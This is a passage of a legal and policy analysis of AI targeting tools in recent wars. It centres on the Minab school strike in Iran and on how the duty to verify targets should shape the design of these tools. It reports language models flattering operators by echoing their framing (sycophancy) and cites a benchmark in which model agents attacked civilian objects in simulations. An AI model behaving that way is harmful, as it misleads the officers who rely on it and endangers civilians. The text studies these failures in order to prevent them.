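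Whichever explanation is right, the delay kept staff from information they could have used to avoid further mistakes. Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, while American forces were still striking Iran. If other entries in the database were as out of date, the analysts handling them would have learned little from Minab. The force also had little basis for estimating how often its targets were wrong.

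Outside pressure has produced few answers. On 2 July the Associated Press (2026) noted that more than 120 days had passed without a final account of the Iran school strike. Lawmakers again demanded the Pentagon's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. He accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated". The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October.

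Others have drawn legal conclusions without it. In March Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. The United Nations mission went further and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In November *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined the available evidence for a violation of the law of armed conflict. A poor check is not enough for the war-crime finding, which also depends on what the people responsible knew or intended. If CNN's sources are right that commanders knew the intelligence was old and chose to proceed, that will matter both to whether the strike violated the law of armed conflict and to whether it was a war crime.

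### Claude and Grok in the Iran campaign

Maven combined several kinds of software, and "AI" in reports about Iran can mean any of them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk in March by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also picked out the unit best placed to strike a target and drafted plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions. Much of this work begins after someone has chosen the target, so heavy use of Maven in a strike does not show that AI helped verify the target.

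Two accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that the results fed into Maven. Maven could suggest targets and help rank them, but his sources said language models were still a long way from making targeting decisions. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The second claim deserves caution. American forces also struck about 1,000 targets that day, so somebody may have attributed to Claude a figure that originally described the whole campaign or all of Maven. "Suggested" could also cover different tasks. Claude might have found new sites in raw intelligence, in which case its errors would put new buildings at risk. Or it might have extracted and ranked entries from the existing target list, where the main danger would be repeating errors already in it. Neither account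 specifies which model or which part of Maven, if any, handled the entry for Minab.

The figure of 2,000 generated targets that Woodcock and Dorsey cite for Grok is even less well supported, because it comes without a description of what Grok received, what it produced or how many of its suggestions staff rejected. Albergotti, Cohen and The Decoder all discuss the campaign without mentioning Grok. Cooper said only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools". The figure may be right, but until someone publishes where it came from and what "generated" means, it is weak evidence about Grok and no evidence about the quality of its targets.

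If Claude summarised intelligence files for analysts, it could have selected evidence that fitted the analyst's question, as commercial models did in the earlier experiments. Manson's report that the military knows its AI is prone to sycophancy makes this more plausible. But no public evidence from Gaza, Somalia or Iran shows a model fitting its answer to an operator's view and so helping to put a civilian on a target list. To find out whether this happened, an investigator would need the questions analysts typed, the answers they received and the files behind those answers. The Pentagon has released none of these for Minab.

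## Whether fast operations reduce what the law requires

On the first day of the Iran war, American forces struck about 1,000 targets, and staff had much less time for their checks than in earlier campaigns. Article 57 requires only feasible checks. If haste can make a check infeasible, staff who skipped it may have acted lawfully. But if a force must choose a pace that leaves time for the check, whoever set the pace may have breached the duty to verify targets.

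### The commander's situation at the time

On one view, the law requires only what the commander could do in the time he had. The definition of "feasible" in a 1996 protocol on mines, which Human Rights Watch cites, supports this because it takes into account "all circumstances ruling at the time". When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that commanders have to decide on the basis of the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time. On this view, a commander with 30 seconds before a rocket launcher disappears would have to make only the checks possible in that time.

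Lawyers reach a similar result through the "reasonable commander" standard. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes it as a comparison with what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time. Dorsey discusses the standard under proportionality, but Woodcock and Dorsey also apply reasonableness to deciding what is a military objective and which precautions are feasible. Honest commanders are not judged in hindsight under this standard, but they still fall short of it if they sincerely believe that five seconds are enough when a competent colleague would have asked for another photograph.

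Official texts give speed some weight. The ICTY committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that a commander choosing between weapons or methods may consider "the timeliness of attack", among other factors. That passage concerns damage around a lawful target, so it does not establish how far speed can reduce the duty to verify that the target is lawful. The Pentagon said in 2023 that commanders could act "at the speed of relevance", but its manual still requires feasible precautions to verify targets.

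This view has a practical strength, because a force could almost always have attacked more slowly, and a duty measured against the slowest imaginable operation would have no limit. The enemy also partly determines the pace of operations.

### Time pressure that a force creates for itself

Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances but calls it "not infinitely elastic". It therefore rejects lack of time as an excuse when a force itself chose the fast method.

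Suppose two forces plan to attack the same building. One gives an analyst an hour to study the file, while the other gives an analyst an hour to study 60 files. If the law considered only the minute available for each file, the second force would have a weaker duty to civilians because it had prepared less.

Human Rights Watch supports this argument with an academic article, not a court decision or a state's declaration. Other rules support it indirectly. The ICTY committee's requirement that commanders set up an effective intelligence system makes sense only if the duty begins well before the final minute. Article 57 also binds those who plan an attack, and planners choose how many targets to strike and when. The general law of state responsibility has a similar rule. Under articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state cannot plead force majeure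 (an irresistible event that prevents it from meeting an obligation) if its own conduct caused the situation. The parallel is imperfect because feasibility defines how much the duty requires, whereas force majeure excuses a breach.

Wolf counts slower operations as a military disadvantage, which a force may weigh against the benefit to civilians. But he also applies the duty to the choice of method, so a planner cannot take an AI tool's pace as given. If analysts working without AI would be slower but misidentify fewer civilians than analysts with a tool, the planner has to consider the slower method before adopting the faster one.

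In reports from Gaza, an anonymous source said that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. The staff would have needed 730 times as many hours to spend as long on each target as before. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice broke the rules on precautions because superiors expected reviewers to keep up with the machine and judged them by how many targets they produced. They do not consider the increase in output unlawful in itself.

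The two views conflict less if the law applies the test separately to each person's decision. An analyst who has one minute per file must do what a competent analyst could do in that minute. The officer who assigned him 60 files an hour decided earlier and had different options, and "circumstances ruling at the time" can also refer to the time of that decision. The analyst might then have met the duty while the officer breached it. This reading fits the wording of Article 57, but no international court appears to have applied it to time pressure created by an AI tool.

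### How routine speed could lower the standard

Woodcock and Dorsey worry that fast, AI-supported operations will change what lawyers regard as reasonable. The standard compares a commander with a competent colleague in similar conditions. If competent colleagues routinely approve targets in a minute, a commander who does the same may look reasonable.

For example, officers might now wait a day for a new photograph before attacking a building whose record is five years old, but stop waiting after several campaigns with a fast tool. A lawyer who then asks what a reasonable commander would have done will find few examples of officers requesting a new photograph. Dorsey adds that commanders who repeatedly follow a tool's recommendations may lose the ability to make complex judgments without it, which would lower the standard further.

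She also describes an older practice in which a number can replace judgment. The United States and some of its allies have used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a preset number of expected civilian deaths. If the estimate for a strike falls below it, an officer may be able to approve the strike without higher-level approval. The law requires a fresh assessment of each attack, but the cutoff encourages officers to check only whether the estimate is low enough. Although the cutoff concerns harm to bystanders, a force could treat a tool's confidence score in the same way when it verifies targets.

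Neither work shows that a court has lowered the standard. A good legal reply is also that a reasonable commander need not be a typical one, so if every force skipped a practicable check, every force would be in breach. Woodcock and Dorsey insist that armed forces keep all their obligations however fast they operate. Their warning is more convincing about practice than about doctrine, since courts rarely examine individual strikes and a force's own lawyers, who know its habits best, make most of these assessments.

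### How many reviewers a fast operation needs

At 1,000 nominations an hour, 20 reviewers working separately have 72 seconds for each one. If a proper check takes five minutes, the force needs 84 reviewers on duty, or it could keep the 20 and reduce the flow to 240 nominations an hour.

| Time for each nomination | Reviewers on duty for 1,000 an hour | Nominations that 20 reviewers can check in an hour |
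|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 20 | 1,000 |
| 5 minutes | 84 | 240 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 120 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 40 |

Running the five-minute check around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 252 people, assuming no days off. That is a lot of people for one headquarters, but few compared with the more than 100,000 who use Maven.

The duty to verify applies to attacks, so a force can also dismiss weak nominations quickly and save the full check for targets it intends to strike. The Iran campaign averaged about 342 American strikes a day. If each strike had one target, a half-hour check of every target would have taken 171 hours of work a day, which 22 people could do in eight-hour shifts. The 1,000 targets of the first day would have taken 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one shift.

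These figures cover only the time a reviewer spends at a desk. She may finish in half an hour and still have to wait a day for a new satellite image. More time may not help much if she spends it rereading the tool's summary. Greipl, in her piece for the Lieber Institute, expects time requirements and similar safeguards to reduce the risk but thinks they are unlikely to be enough, because assumptions built into the tool also shape the decision. Wolf likewise says the value of a human check depends on the reviewers' time, training and working hours, and on how well they can understand the system.

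### Planned strikes and urgent strikes

It is hard to argue that providing enough reviewers for a planned campaign is impracticable. A commander cannot recruit 64 analysts the afternoon before an attack, but can borrow staff from other units, start the checks weeks earlier, or strike fewer targets on the first day. Article 57 may not cover a ministry's general recruitment policy, which is further removed from any particular attack. Still, a staff shortage is a weaker excuse when leaders have created it, as the Pentagon did by cutting its civilian harm staff before the war with Iran.

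The best argument for haste in a planned campaign is surprise. Hitting air defences and missile sites on the same night may save the attacking pilots' lives, and waiting could give the enemy time to move the launchers. These are proper military reasons to attack many targets at once, but they don't justify checking them all at once. The compound in Minab had reportedly been on a target list for years, so staff could have examined it long before anyone set the date of the attack.

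Urgent strikes are harder. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, published a scenario in which a commander has ninety seconds to decide on a strike that involves a partner country. He asks his legal officer whose standard applies, then radios the partner's intelligence officer with a question he improvises. The strike goes well, but the commander later reflects that he was lucky to have invented the right procedure, since nobody had written one.

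Hiring more people would not have lengthened those ninety seconds, but the force could have decided in advance which question to ask and who had to answer it. It could also have kept some reviewers free for urgent cases, so that several people could work on one file instead of each facing a queue. If these steps were practicable for the planners, failing to take them may breach the duty, even if the commander on the spot acted as well as anyone could.

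A commander must make only the checks that are feasible, but running out of time does not make an uncertain target a military objective. If doubt remains, the presumption of civilian status applies, so he may have to check for only a few seconds and still have to hold fire. Urgency can still matter, because states disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack. If Sari is right that the required certainty depends partly on the military advantage, a commander could need less evidence to attack a launcher about to fire on a town than to attack a suspected courier asleep at home.

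### Whether the check must be independent of the tool

Article 57 does not expressly require a check to be independent. If an officer looks at the photograph a classifier has labelled and sees a rocket launcher, that could reasonably count as verification, because she makes her own judgment even though she uses the same data as the tool. But an officer who only reads a language model's summary of a man's contacts and finds it persuasive has not examined the contacts.

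Wolf treats both of his checks, reviewing the tool's data and applying a new feature, as possible precautions. In his view, which of them the law requires in a given case depends on what is feasible, and no general rule requires a second source to confirm every target.

The ordinary meaning of "verify" nevertheless suggests that a check must at least be able to show when a nomination is wrong. Reading a summary that contains only incriminating facts can hardly do this, and neither can comparing a tool's label with the database entry the tool copied it from. In planned strikes, checking a separate source such as a recent image or a public map will often be practicable, and the case for requiring it is then strong. When a launcher appears on a drone feed for two minutes, the feed may be the only source available.

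A force's own rules can help show what is practicable. Israel states that an analyst must examine each Habsora suggestion independently, so it would have difficulty arguing that independent examination is generally infeasible. The Washington Post reported that Israel reduced the human-derived evidence it required for a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. If so, the earlier rule suggests that requiring two pieces was once practicable. The looser rule may still be lawful, because the war may have changed what was practicable, but the force should be able to explain what changed.

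### Whether a tool's "yes" removes doubt

In the earlier example of 100 nominations, a "yes" from the independent tool raised the probability that a nomination was military from 70 to 95 per cent, while a "yes" from a tool that always agreed with the staff left it at 70. The officer sees the same "yes" in both cases and may feel equally sure.

Under the reasonable commander standard, her feeling cannot settle the matter. A competent commander who knew that the tool only repeated the staff's opinion would have as much doubt after its answer as before. Whether this changes the legal result depends on the standard of certainty. Seventy per cent satisfies Norway's test, under which the person must be more likely than not a lawful target. A state that demands "reasonable certainty" might permit an attack at 95 per cent and forbid it at 70, so a tool that only repeats the staff's opinion could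 make the difference between a lawful attack and an unlawful one.

The officer usually can't tell from the tool's answer how often it repeats her own view back to her. Sari lists assessing the reliability of information as a step in verification, and that assessment requires somebody to have measured how often the tool does this. Without that measurement, the officer has little basis for treating the tool's agreement as a second opinion.

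### When the force knows about the weakness

If Manson is right that the American military knows its AI is prone to sycophancy, that knowledge is part of the information available to the force. A commander who has been briefed on the problem cannot reasonably treat the tool's agreement as if it came from a separate analyst. If a test unit knows about the problem and never tells him, he may have acted reasonably on what he knew, and the failure lies with the people who gave him the tool without the warning.

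Old records raise the same issue, and more detail about them is public. Woodcock and Dorsey draw on a Sky documentary in which a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency described how the agency maintained its records on Iran. Internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. According to the analyst, staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and updated even those far more slowly than the rules required. Analysts routinely warned senior personnel, who considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

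This is one person's testimony, but it bears directly on feasibility. The agency set the interval itself and presumably considered it achievable. A rough calculation suggests that a basic check would not have required an impractical number of staff. If there were 200,000 sites and analysts spent half an hour looking for visible changes at each one every five years, the work would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time analysts. A proper revalidation takes longer, but even a brief look might reveal a visible change such as a playground.

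Woodcock and Dorsey write that using information known to be outdated is arguably "reckless disregard" and that commanders should have known of the risk at Minab. Their argument is stronger on the failure to take precautions. A warning that many records are old gives a commander good reason to check again, and if he could practicably have done so, he breached the duty by going ahead without checking. The warning is weaker evidence that he knew this particular building was a school. An analyst had noticed that it was, but the analyst's note never reached the commanders.

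### Honest mistakes and the responsibility of the state

Some mistaken strikes break no rule. If a family moves into an empty command post an hour before an attack and no available sensor could have revealed it, the commander has made an honest and reasonable mistake. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that truly accidental harm to civilians does not violate the law, but they fear that AI will widen the range of mistakes that lawyers will call reasonable.

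An officer can also breach the duty to verify without harming any civilian, because the duty concerns conduct. She breaches it if she skips an easy check, even if the building she hits turns out to be a barracks. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that using tools whose behaviour an attacker cannot anticipate does not satisfy the rules, whether or not civilians are harmed in a particular case.

A state is responsible for breaches by its armed forces even if nobody intended them. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, where the case demands it, liable to pay compensation. Customary law also makes states outside the treaty responsible for their forces. This matters when several people contribute to a failure. For example, an analyst may have done everything possible in 72 seconds, while a planner two levels up could have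 provided more time. A victim's lawyer can rely on the planner's breach without proving that any one person had all the relevant facts.

Woodcock and Dorsey point out that AI systems spread information along paths that are hard to trace, so investigators may be unable to establish what information was available and who ignored it.

### Criminal responsibility of operators

Convicting an individual requires proof of that person's state of mind, which is harder to establish when the person trusted a machine. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) examines this problem for autonomous weapons under human supervision. These include systems that need an operator's permission to fire, which are close to decision-support systems.

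One of Coco's examples is an American Patriot missile battery that misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi missile on 22 March 2003. The operators had about a minute to decide. They could have overridden the system, but they trusted it, partly because of poor training, and their missile killed both men aboard the aircraft. Coco asks whether the operators would have committed a war crime if the aircraft had been civilian. His answer depends on the mental element, the state of mind that the prosecution must prove.

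| Mental element | What the prosecution must prove | Operator who trusted the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge, the usual rule at the International Criminal Court (ICC) | The operator knew the victims were civilians and meant to attack them | Very unlikely to be guilty |
| Recklessness, which the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted for attacks on civilians | The operator foresaw that the victims might be civilians and accepted the risk | Guilty only if he was aware of the risk |
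| Negligence, which a national law could adopt | A reasonable person would have noticed and avoided the risk | Possibly guilty |

At the ICC, the tool's error will usually defeat a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, because the operator believed the target was military and so did not know that the victim was a civilian. One scholar has suggested that the court could treat wilful blindness as knowledge if an operator avoided information that would have cast doubt on the tool. According to Coco, no ICC judgment has done so, and the prosecution might still fail to prove that the operator intended to attack civilians.

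The defence of mistake of fact leads to the same result. At the ICC, the operator's mistake must be honest, but it need not be reasonable. If his belief was very unreasonable, however, judges may infer that he did not really hold it. Some honest mistakes also provide no defence. For example, an operator who means to kill one civilian and kills another still intended to attack a civilian.

Recklessness covers more cases but has a similar gap. An operator who suspects that the tool is wrong and approves the strike anyway may be guilty, but a less careful operator who trusts it completely has a better defence, because he sees no risk to accept. A tool that removes an operator's doubts therefore removes much of the evidence needed to convict him.

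Amoroso and colleagues try to close part of this gap with Lavender's reported error rate. They argue that if Israel knew that about one identification in ten was wrong, it accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it was not allowed to attack, and individuals could be criminally responsible. The arithmetic supports the claim of virtual certainty. If the error rate is 10 per cent and errors are independent, a list of 50 names has a 99.5 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. The ICC's definition of intent also includes consequences that a person knows will occur in the ordinary course of events.

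On its own, however, the argument would apply to almost any long campaign. Even with an error rate of 1 per cent, a force that carries out 500 strikes is 99.3 per cent likely to make at least one mistake. A court would also have to decide whether to assess the commander's knowledge across the whole list or for each attack. In any single attack, the target was probably lawful. The case would be stronger against someone who knew the error rate, had a practicable way to reduce it, and told staff not to use it.

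### Responsibility of those above the operator

That person is more likely to be a senior officer than a reviewer. Senior staff see test results, choose the cut-off and set the pace, while the reviewer may know only what is on the screen. A commander who orders an attack can be prosecuted for his own conduct, but the prosecution must again prove he had the required state of mind.

Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Coco considers whether this could apply to a commander who let his staff trust a machine too much. He thinks this is more promising than treating the machine itself as the commander's subordinate, a theory that has found no support in practice or case law. But the commander can be guilty on this basis only if the staff committed a crime, and they probably did not if they trusted the machine so much that they lacked the required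 intent.

Coco concludes that an operator who approves a machine's mistake, or fails to correct it, is criminally responsible only where the law punishes negligence or a similar failure to notice a risk. He suggests that lawmakers consider creating such offences, or even offences that require no proof of a mental element, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Early studies found that people who were accountable for their decisions deferred less to machines, although he acknowledges that researchers dispute this.

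Under a negligence offence, the operator could again argue that he had too little time. The court would ask what a reasonable person would have done in his circumstances, and a reasonable person with 72 seconds for each file might also have missed the error. If the offence covered only the person who approved the target, he would be acquitted and the officer who set the pace would never face trial. An offence without any mental element would be worse in one respect, because it could convict the operator for an error he had no time to find. To cover the decision that caused the shortage of time, lawmakers would have to extend the offence to those who set the pace and the staffing.

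## Design requirements that follow from the duty

Before a strike, a force can change its tools and procedures so that staff are more likely to reject a wrong nomination. No treaty lists the features a targeting tool must have, but Article 57 requires a force to do everything feasible to verify targets, so it needs a good reason to leave out a practicable feature that would catch errors. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, August 2026) argues that the legal standard can rise when technology makes extra precautions feasible. If software can search every business listing in a city within a minute, a commander would struggle to argue that the search is impracticable.

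Most of the proposed measures respond to a documented failure, but no armed force appears to have published a trial of any of them with staff who verify targets.

### Keeping the analyst's judgement apart from the tool's answer

In the example of the phone repairman, the tool summarized the analyst's own suspicion, and his superior counted the summary as a second opinion. An analyst should therefore record what he thinks, how sure he is and why before he sees the tool's answer. Investigators could then tell whether two opinions were independent, which they could not do for the crew of the Vincennes. The force could also see how often analysts change their minds after reading the tool's answer, and in which direction.

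The evidence that recording an analyst's judgment before showing the tool's output prevents mistakes is weak. In simulated drone strikes, participants answered first and still deferred to a robot that disagreed at random. Writing down a suspicion may also make an analyst more attached to it. The record is mainly useful for measuring the tool's influence on the analyst, and the tool must not have access to it.

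When software nominates a target, the reviewer has no earlier judgement to record. The force could instead show her the photographs or call records without the tool's label or score, mixed with files on people the tool did not flag, so that she could not assume everyone she reviews is a suspect. This adds files to read, so a busy headquarters might do it only for a random sample of nominations.

The tool should also receive a question that leaves out the analyst's hypothesis. "What do these records show about this man's work and contacts?" leaves more answers open than "Summarise this man's links to the group." The evidence for this measure is better. The British government's AI Security Institute found that models agree more with users who seem more committed to a view. It also found that instructing a model to rephrase the user's input as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more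 than telling it not to be sycophantic.

Software can do this rephrasing automatically, so the protection need not depend on how a tired analyst words a query. But a question such as "Is this man a courier?" may still steer the model because it mentions the suspected role. A safer tool would build its query from a form that names the person and the period but not the alleged role. The analyst could then ask a pointed follow-up question, provided the system kept the first answer.

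Nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to intelligence files. Neutral wording also does not correct mistakes that a classifier learned from the staff's past nominations.

### Searching for evidence that the target is civilian

Because Article 57 also requires attackers to verify that a target is not civilian, searching only for signs of military use covers just half of the task. The tool should therefore search separately for signs of civilian use and display the results beside the case for attack. If it finds none, it should list the sources it searched and those it could not reach. At Minab, some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence and seem to have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance.

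The US military added a search of this kind to Maven after that strike, but has published no results. Shoker and Dorsey describe another Pentagon claim, that an AI assistant called AskSage cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it does not show whether the assistant made staff more accurate. But if the figure is right, a check that used to take 100 minutes now takes three, and the Pentagon would struggle to argue that the check is not feasible.

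Displaying contrary evidence may not be enough. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, 75 per cent of the pilots did so. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same error.

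Three researchers from Delft University of Technology distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Displaying the evidence prominently helps the first group. For the second, the system could block approval until the reviewer has explained in writing why contrary evidence, such as a playground in the photograph, does not change the conclusion.

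Accurate facts and a general warning about bias are not enough either. *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a formal model from MIT in which a perfectly rational user who knows about the risk of sycophancy drifts into false beliefs even when shown only true statements.

### Showing the source, age and origin of each record

Every item in a file should show who collected it, when they collected it, and when somebody last checked it. These dates can differ greatly. An image from 2019 is seven years old even if a clerk re-entered it in the database last week.

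If a record is too old, the system should block approval until someone has checked the target again. The strike on the school is strong evidence of the failure this requirement addresses. A warning would probably be too weak, since CNN's sources say commanders bypassed the warnings they had. The age limit should depend on the target, because a bunker may stay in place for decades but a person can leave an armed group in an afternoon.

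A strict block would have made many Iranian targets unavailable on the first day of the war. Commanders would probably have demanded an exception, or staff might have renewed the dates without checking anything. The system should therefore renew a date only on the basis of a new observation, and record a named officer's reasons for every exception. The officer could still be wrong, but the record would let investigators identify who accepted the risk.

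The file should also show when several items come from the same original report. Suppose a building is equally likely to be military or civilian, and a certain kind of report is three times as likely to appear if the building is military. One report raises the probability that the building is military from 50 to 75 per cent. Three independent reports raise it to 96 per cent. If two of the three only copy the other, the probability is still 75 per cent.

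A new system can give each report an identifier and attach it to every summary, label or score that relies on the report. Old records are harder to trace, and allied services often conceal their sources. When the origin of an entry can't be traced, the tool should mark it as unknown, so that reviewers do not count three matching entries as three confirmations when they may all repeat one report. No public data show how often targeting files contain such duplicates.

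### Making rejection easy and measuring whether it happens

If an officer does nothing, the nomination should lapse. The law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, and a screen that treats silence as approval reverses that presumption. Approving and rejecting should take the same number of steps and require equally detailed reasons, which would add little burden.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) offers some evidence that interfaces and organisational practice both affect automation bias. From cases involving Airbus and Boeing aircraft, it concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. It also compares the US Army's Patriot missile units with the Navy's Aegis crews, and finds a bias towards the system in the Army's approach and towards the human in the Navy's. It attributes this to differences in training, doctrine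 and procedure. Making the reject button as easy to use as the approve button will therefore achieve little in a headquarters that rewards only approvals.

A force can test whether reviewers reject errors by inserting nominations it knows to be false. A headquarters that reviews 340 nominations a day and adds one false file for every 50 real ones would collect about 200 results in a month. If reviewers rejected 120 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. After only 20 results, the margin would be about 21 points.

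The false files must resemble real mistakes, such as the nomination of a repairman with suspicious contacts, because absurd nominations would make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. The system must remove each false file before it reaches a target list, whatever the reviewer decides. It must also keep the files out of the intelligence database, where an invented courier could be used as evidence against a real person.

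The force should log approval rates, review times, overrides and whether reviewers opened the underlying evidence. These records are hard to interpret alone, because a 95 per cent approval rate could reflect excellent nominations or inattentive reviewers, and 20 seconds may be enough to review some files but not others. Comparing review times with how many of the inserted errors reviewers caught can show whether they miss more when they work faster.

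Logs can also change reviewers' behaviour, depending on how superiors use them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and others in which accountability reduced automation errors only when participants had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. They also cite a 1989 study by Tetlock and Boettger for a more sceptical view. A force that uses its logs to rank reviewers by speed could lose the benefit altogether.

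### Training the model and its users

Kwik proposes changing the model, training its users, and preparing procedures for when both fail. According to the Asser Institute, developers could train a model on language in which people challenge wrong assumptions, and penalise inaccurate agreement. The institute cites DefGPT, a chatbot the Dutch army is developing for wartime use, as an example of the kind of assistant at issue.

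Developers can penalise a model for inaccurate agreement only if they know the right answer. They can look up the capital of a country, but they often cannot establish whether a man belonged to an armed group. If they use analysts' past judgments as the answers, they may penalise the model for correcting an analyst who was wrong. To avoid this, a force would need a separate set of cases that it had resolved with later or better evidence.

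Kwik also wants officers to learn which phrases trigger agreement and avoid them. He considers this training an important complement to design, which he thinks can never remove sycophancy completely. His argument is theoretical, and training did not fully protect the physicians who received suggestions with planted errors. Staff would also have to stop using the phrase "we assess that", which is a habit in their profession. Automatic rephrasing seems a more dependable first measure, with training to explain why the system does it.

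### Reflection machines, defeaters and explanations

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two kinds of software designed to slow the operator's acceptance of an answer. A reflection machine displays questions for the operator to consider, such as why the tool flagged this building, what else could explain the calls, and what the tool might have missed. A defeater is a signal that gives the operator a reason to doubt the output.

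Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) distinguish two types of defeater. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt that the data are reliable. At Minab, a notice that the database entry was ten years old would have been one. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, as a business listing for a school at the same coordinates would have been. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because they give the operator a competing answer to weigh.

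Reflection machines are intended for critical points in the targeting process, but not as another layer of authorisation. Their proponents accept that such prompts do not suit decisions that people must make within seconds, and that operators may come to answer them by rote. To prevent rote answers, they suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the operator has written. A language model could ask these questions, but they warn that the model and its user may adapt to each other over time until the questions become sycophantic and only confirm the user's view.

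They also argue that people are less likely to defer to a machine that asks questions than to one that states facts. This is only partly convincing, because a question such as "Have you considered his two visits to the weapons street?" directs attention as firmly as a statement would. The proposal is well reasoned but largely untested, and nobody appears to have tried it in target verification.

Having the software explain its suggestions is a more common proposal, but the evidence for it is worse. Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more. "Flagged because he changed his phone four times" may accurately describe the software's calculation, but it does not show that the man is a fighter. Someone who reads this explanation has a reason to believe the suggestion and may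 feel that he has checked it.

In a 1998 study, 84 students read identical reasoning and judged it more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer system than when they thought it came from a human adviser. Jovchevski and colleagues list a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti among the works that treat excessive trust as a primary cause of automation bias. If excessive trust is the main cause, an explanation that increases trust in both right and wrong answers makes the problem worse.

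In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey reported that people tended to over-rely more on aids that recommended a specific action than on aids that only supported their analysis. A tool that shows all of a man's calls, including innocent ones, is therefore probably safer than one that recommends approval and gives three reasons.

### An acceptance test for sycophancy

Before using a language model, a force should give it the same case with opposite framings and report the share of answers that change. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni use a similar method in their PARROT framework, which compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version that asserts a false answer with authority. PARROT also tracks changes in the model's confidence and sorts the results into eight categories, including "sycophantic agreement" and "stubborn error".

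For targeting, the test requires files on sites whose true use the force already knows. In an invented example, a tool assesses 200 buildings under three framings, and every change in its assessments is toward what the operator suggests.

| Buildings | Called military after a neutral question | Called military after "we assess that this is a command post" | Called military after "we assess that this is a school" | Answers that change between the opposite framings |
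|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 military | 90 | 97 | 60 | 37 |
| 100 civilian | 10 | 35 | 4 | 31 |

The tool changes 68 of its 200 answers, or 34 per cent. The most dangerous result for civilians is that the number of buildings wrongly called military rises from 10 to 35 when the operator suspects a command post. The force should also ask the neutral question twice. If 3 per cent of the answers change when the wording stays the same, that much of the variation is due to chance.

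The report has to include accuracy and changes in the model's confidence as well as the share of changed answers, because a low share alone does not make a tool good. For example, a tool that labels every building as military never changes its answer, but it gets every civilian building wrong.

The testers should use several wordings, taken from questions analysts ask in practice, because Parikh's models changed their answers under some phrasings but not others. They also need enough files, since even if no answer changes in 100 files, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as 3 per cent. Every new version of a model needs a fresh test, which is demanding for the Pentagon because it wants to adopt leading models within 30 days of release.

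### What Drinkall's benchmark measures

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) shows that even an extensive test of models in targeting can leave out sycophancy. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as agents and chose military actions over many turns. These models are now old, and he did not claim to predict how military versions would behave.

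He used four metrics. Two count attacks on civilian objects and on objects with both civilian and military uses. The other two measure the average and maximum number of simulated civilian casualties a model accepts.

All three models attacked civilian objects in the simulations, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average value for accepted casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The choice of model therefore matters to buyers, and a short test may miss behaviour that emerges in a long session.

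But the models in these simulations choose actions themselves, and there is no operator whose view they could adopt. None of the metrics measures whether a model confirms an analyst's mistaken target nomination. A model could refuse every attack on a known school and still agree with an officer who suggests that the school is a barracks.

Shoker and Dorsey would test the whole system, including the data, the interface, the staff, the chain of command and the pace. They point out that developers' standard safety tests do not cover the law of armed conflict or military decision support. The framing test has a similar limit, because it examines only the model. A force still needs to insert false nominations to learn whether its reviewers catch the errors that reach them.

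### Delay, alarm fatigue and distrust

Article 57 allows a force to weigh the delay these measures cause. Software can rephrase a query, display dates and trace origins with almost no delay, while written judgments and reflective questions take minutes. If a launcher is about to fire, a commander could reasonably skip the writing and keep the automatic checks. Delay is a weak reason to skip the writing for a building that has been on a target list for years.

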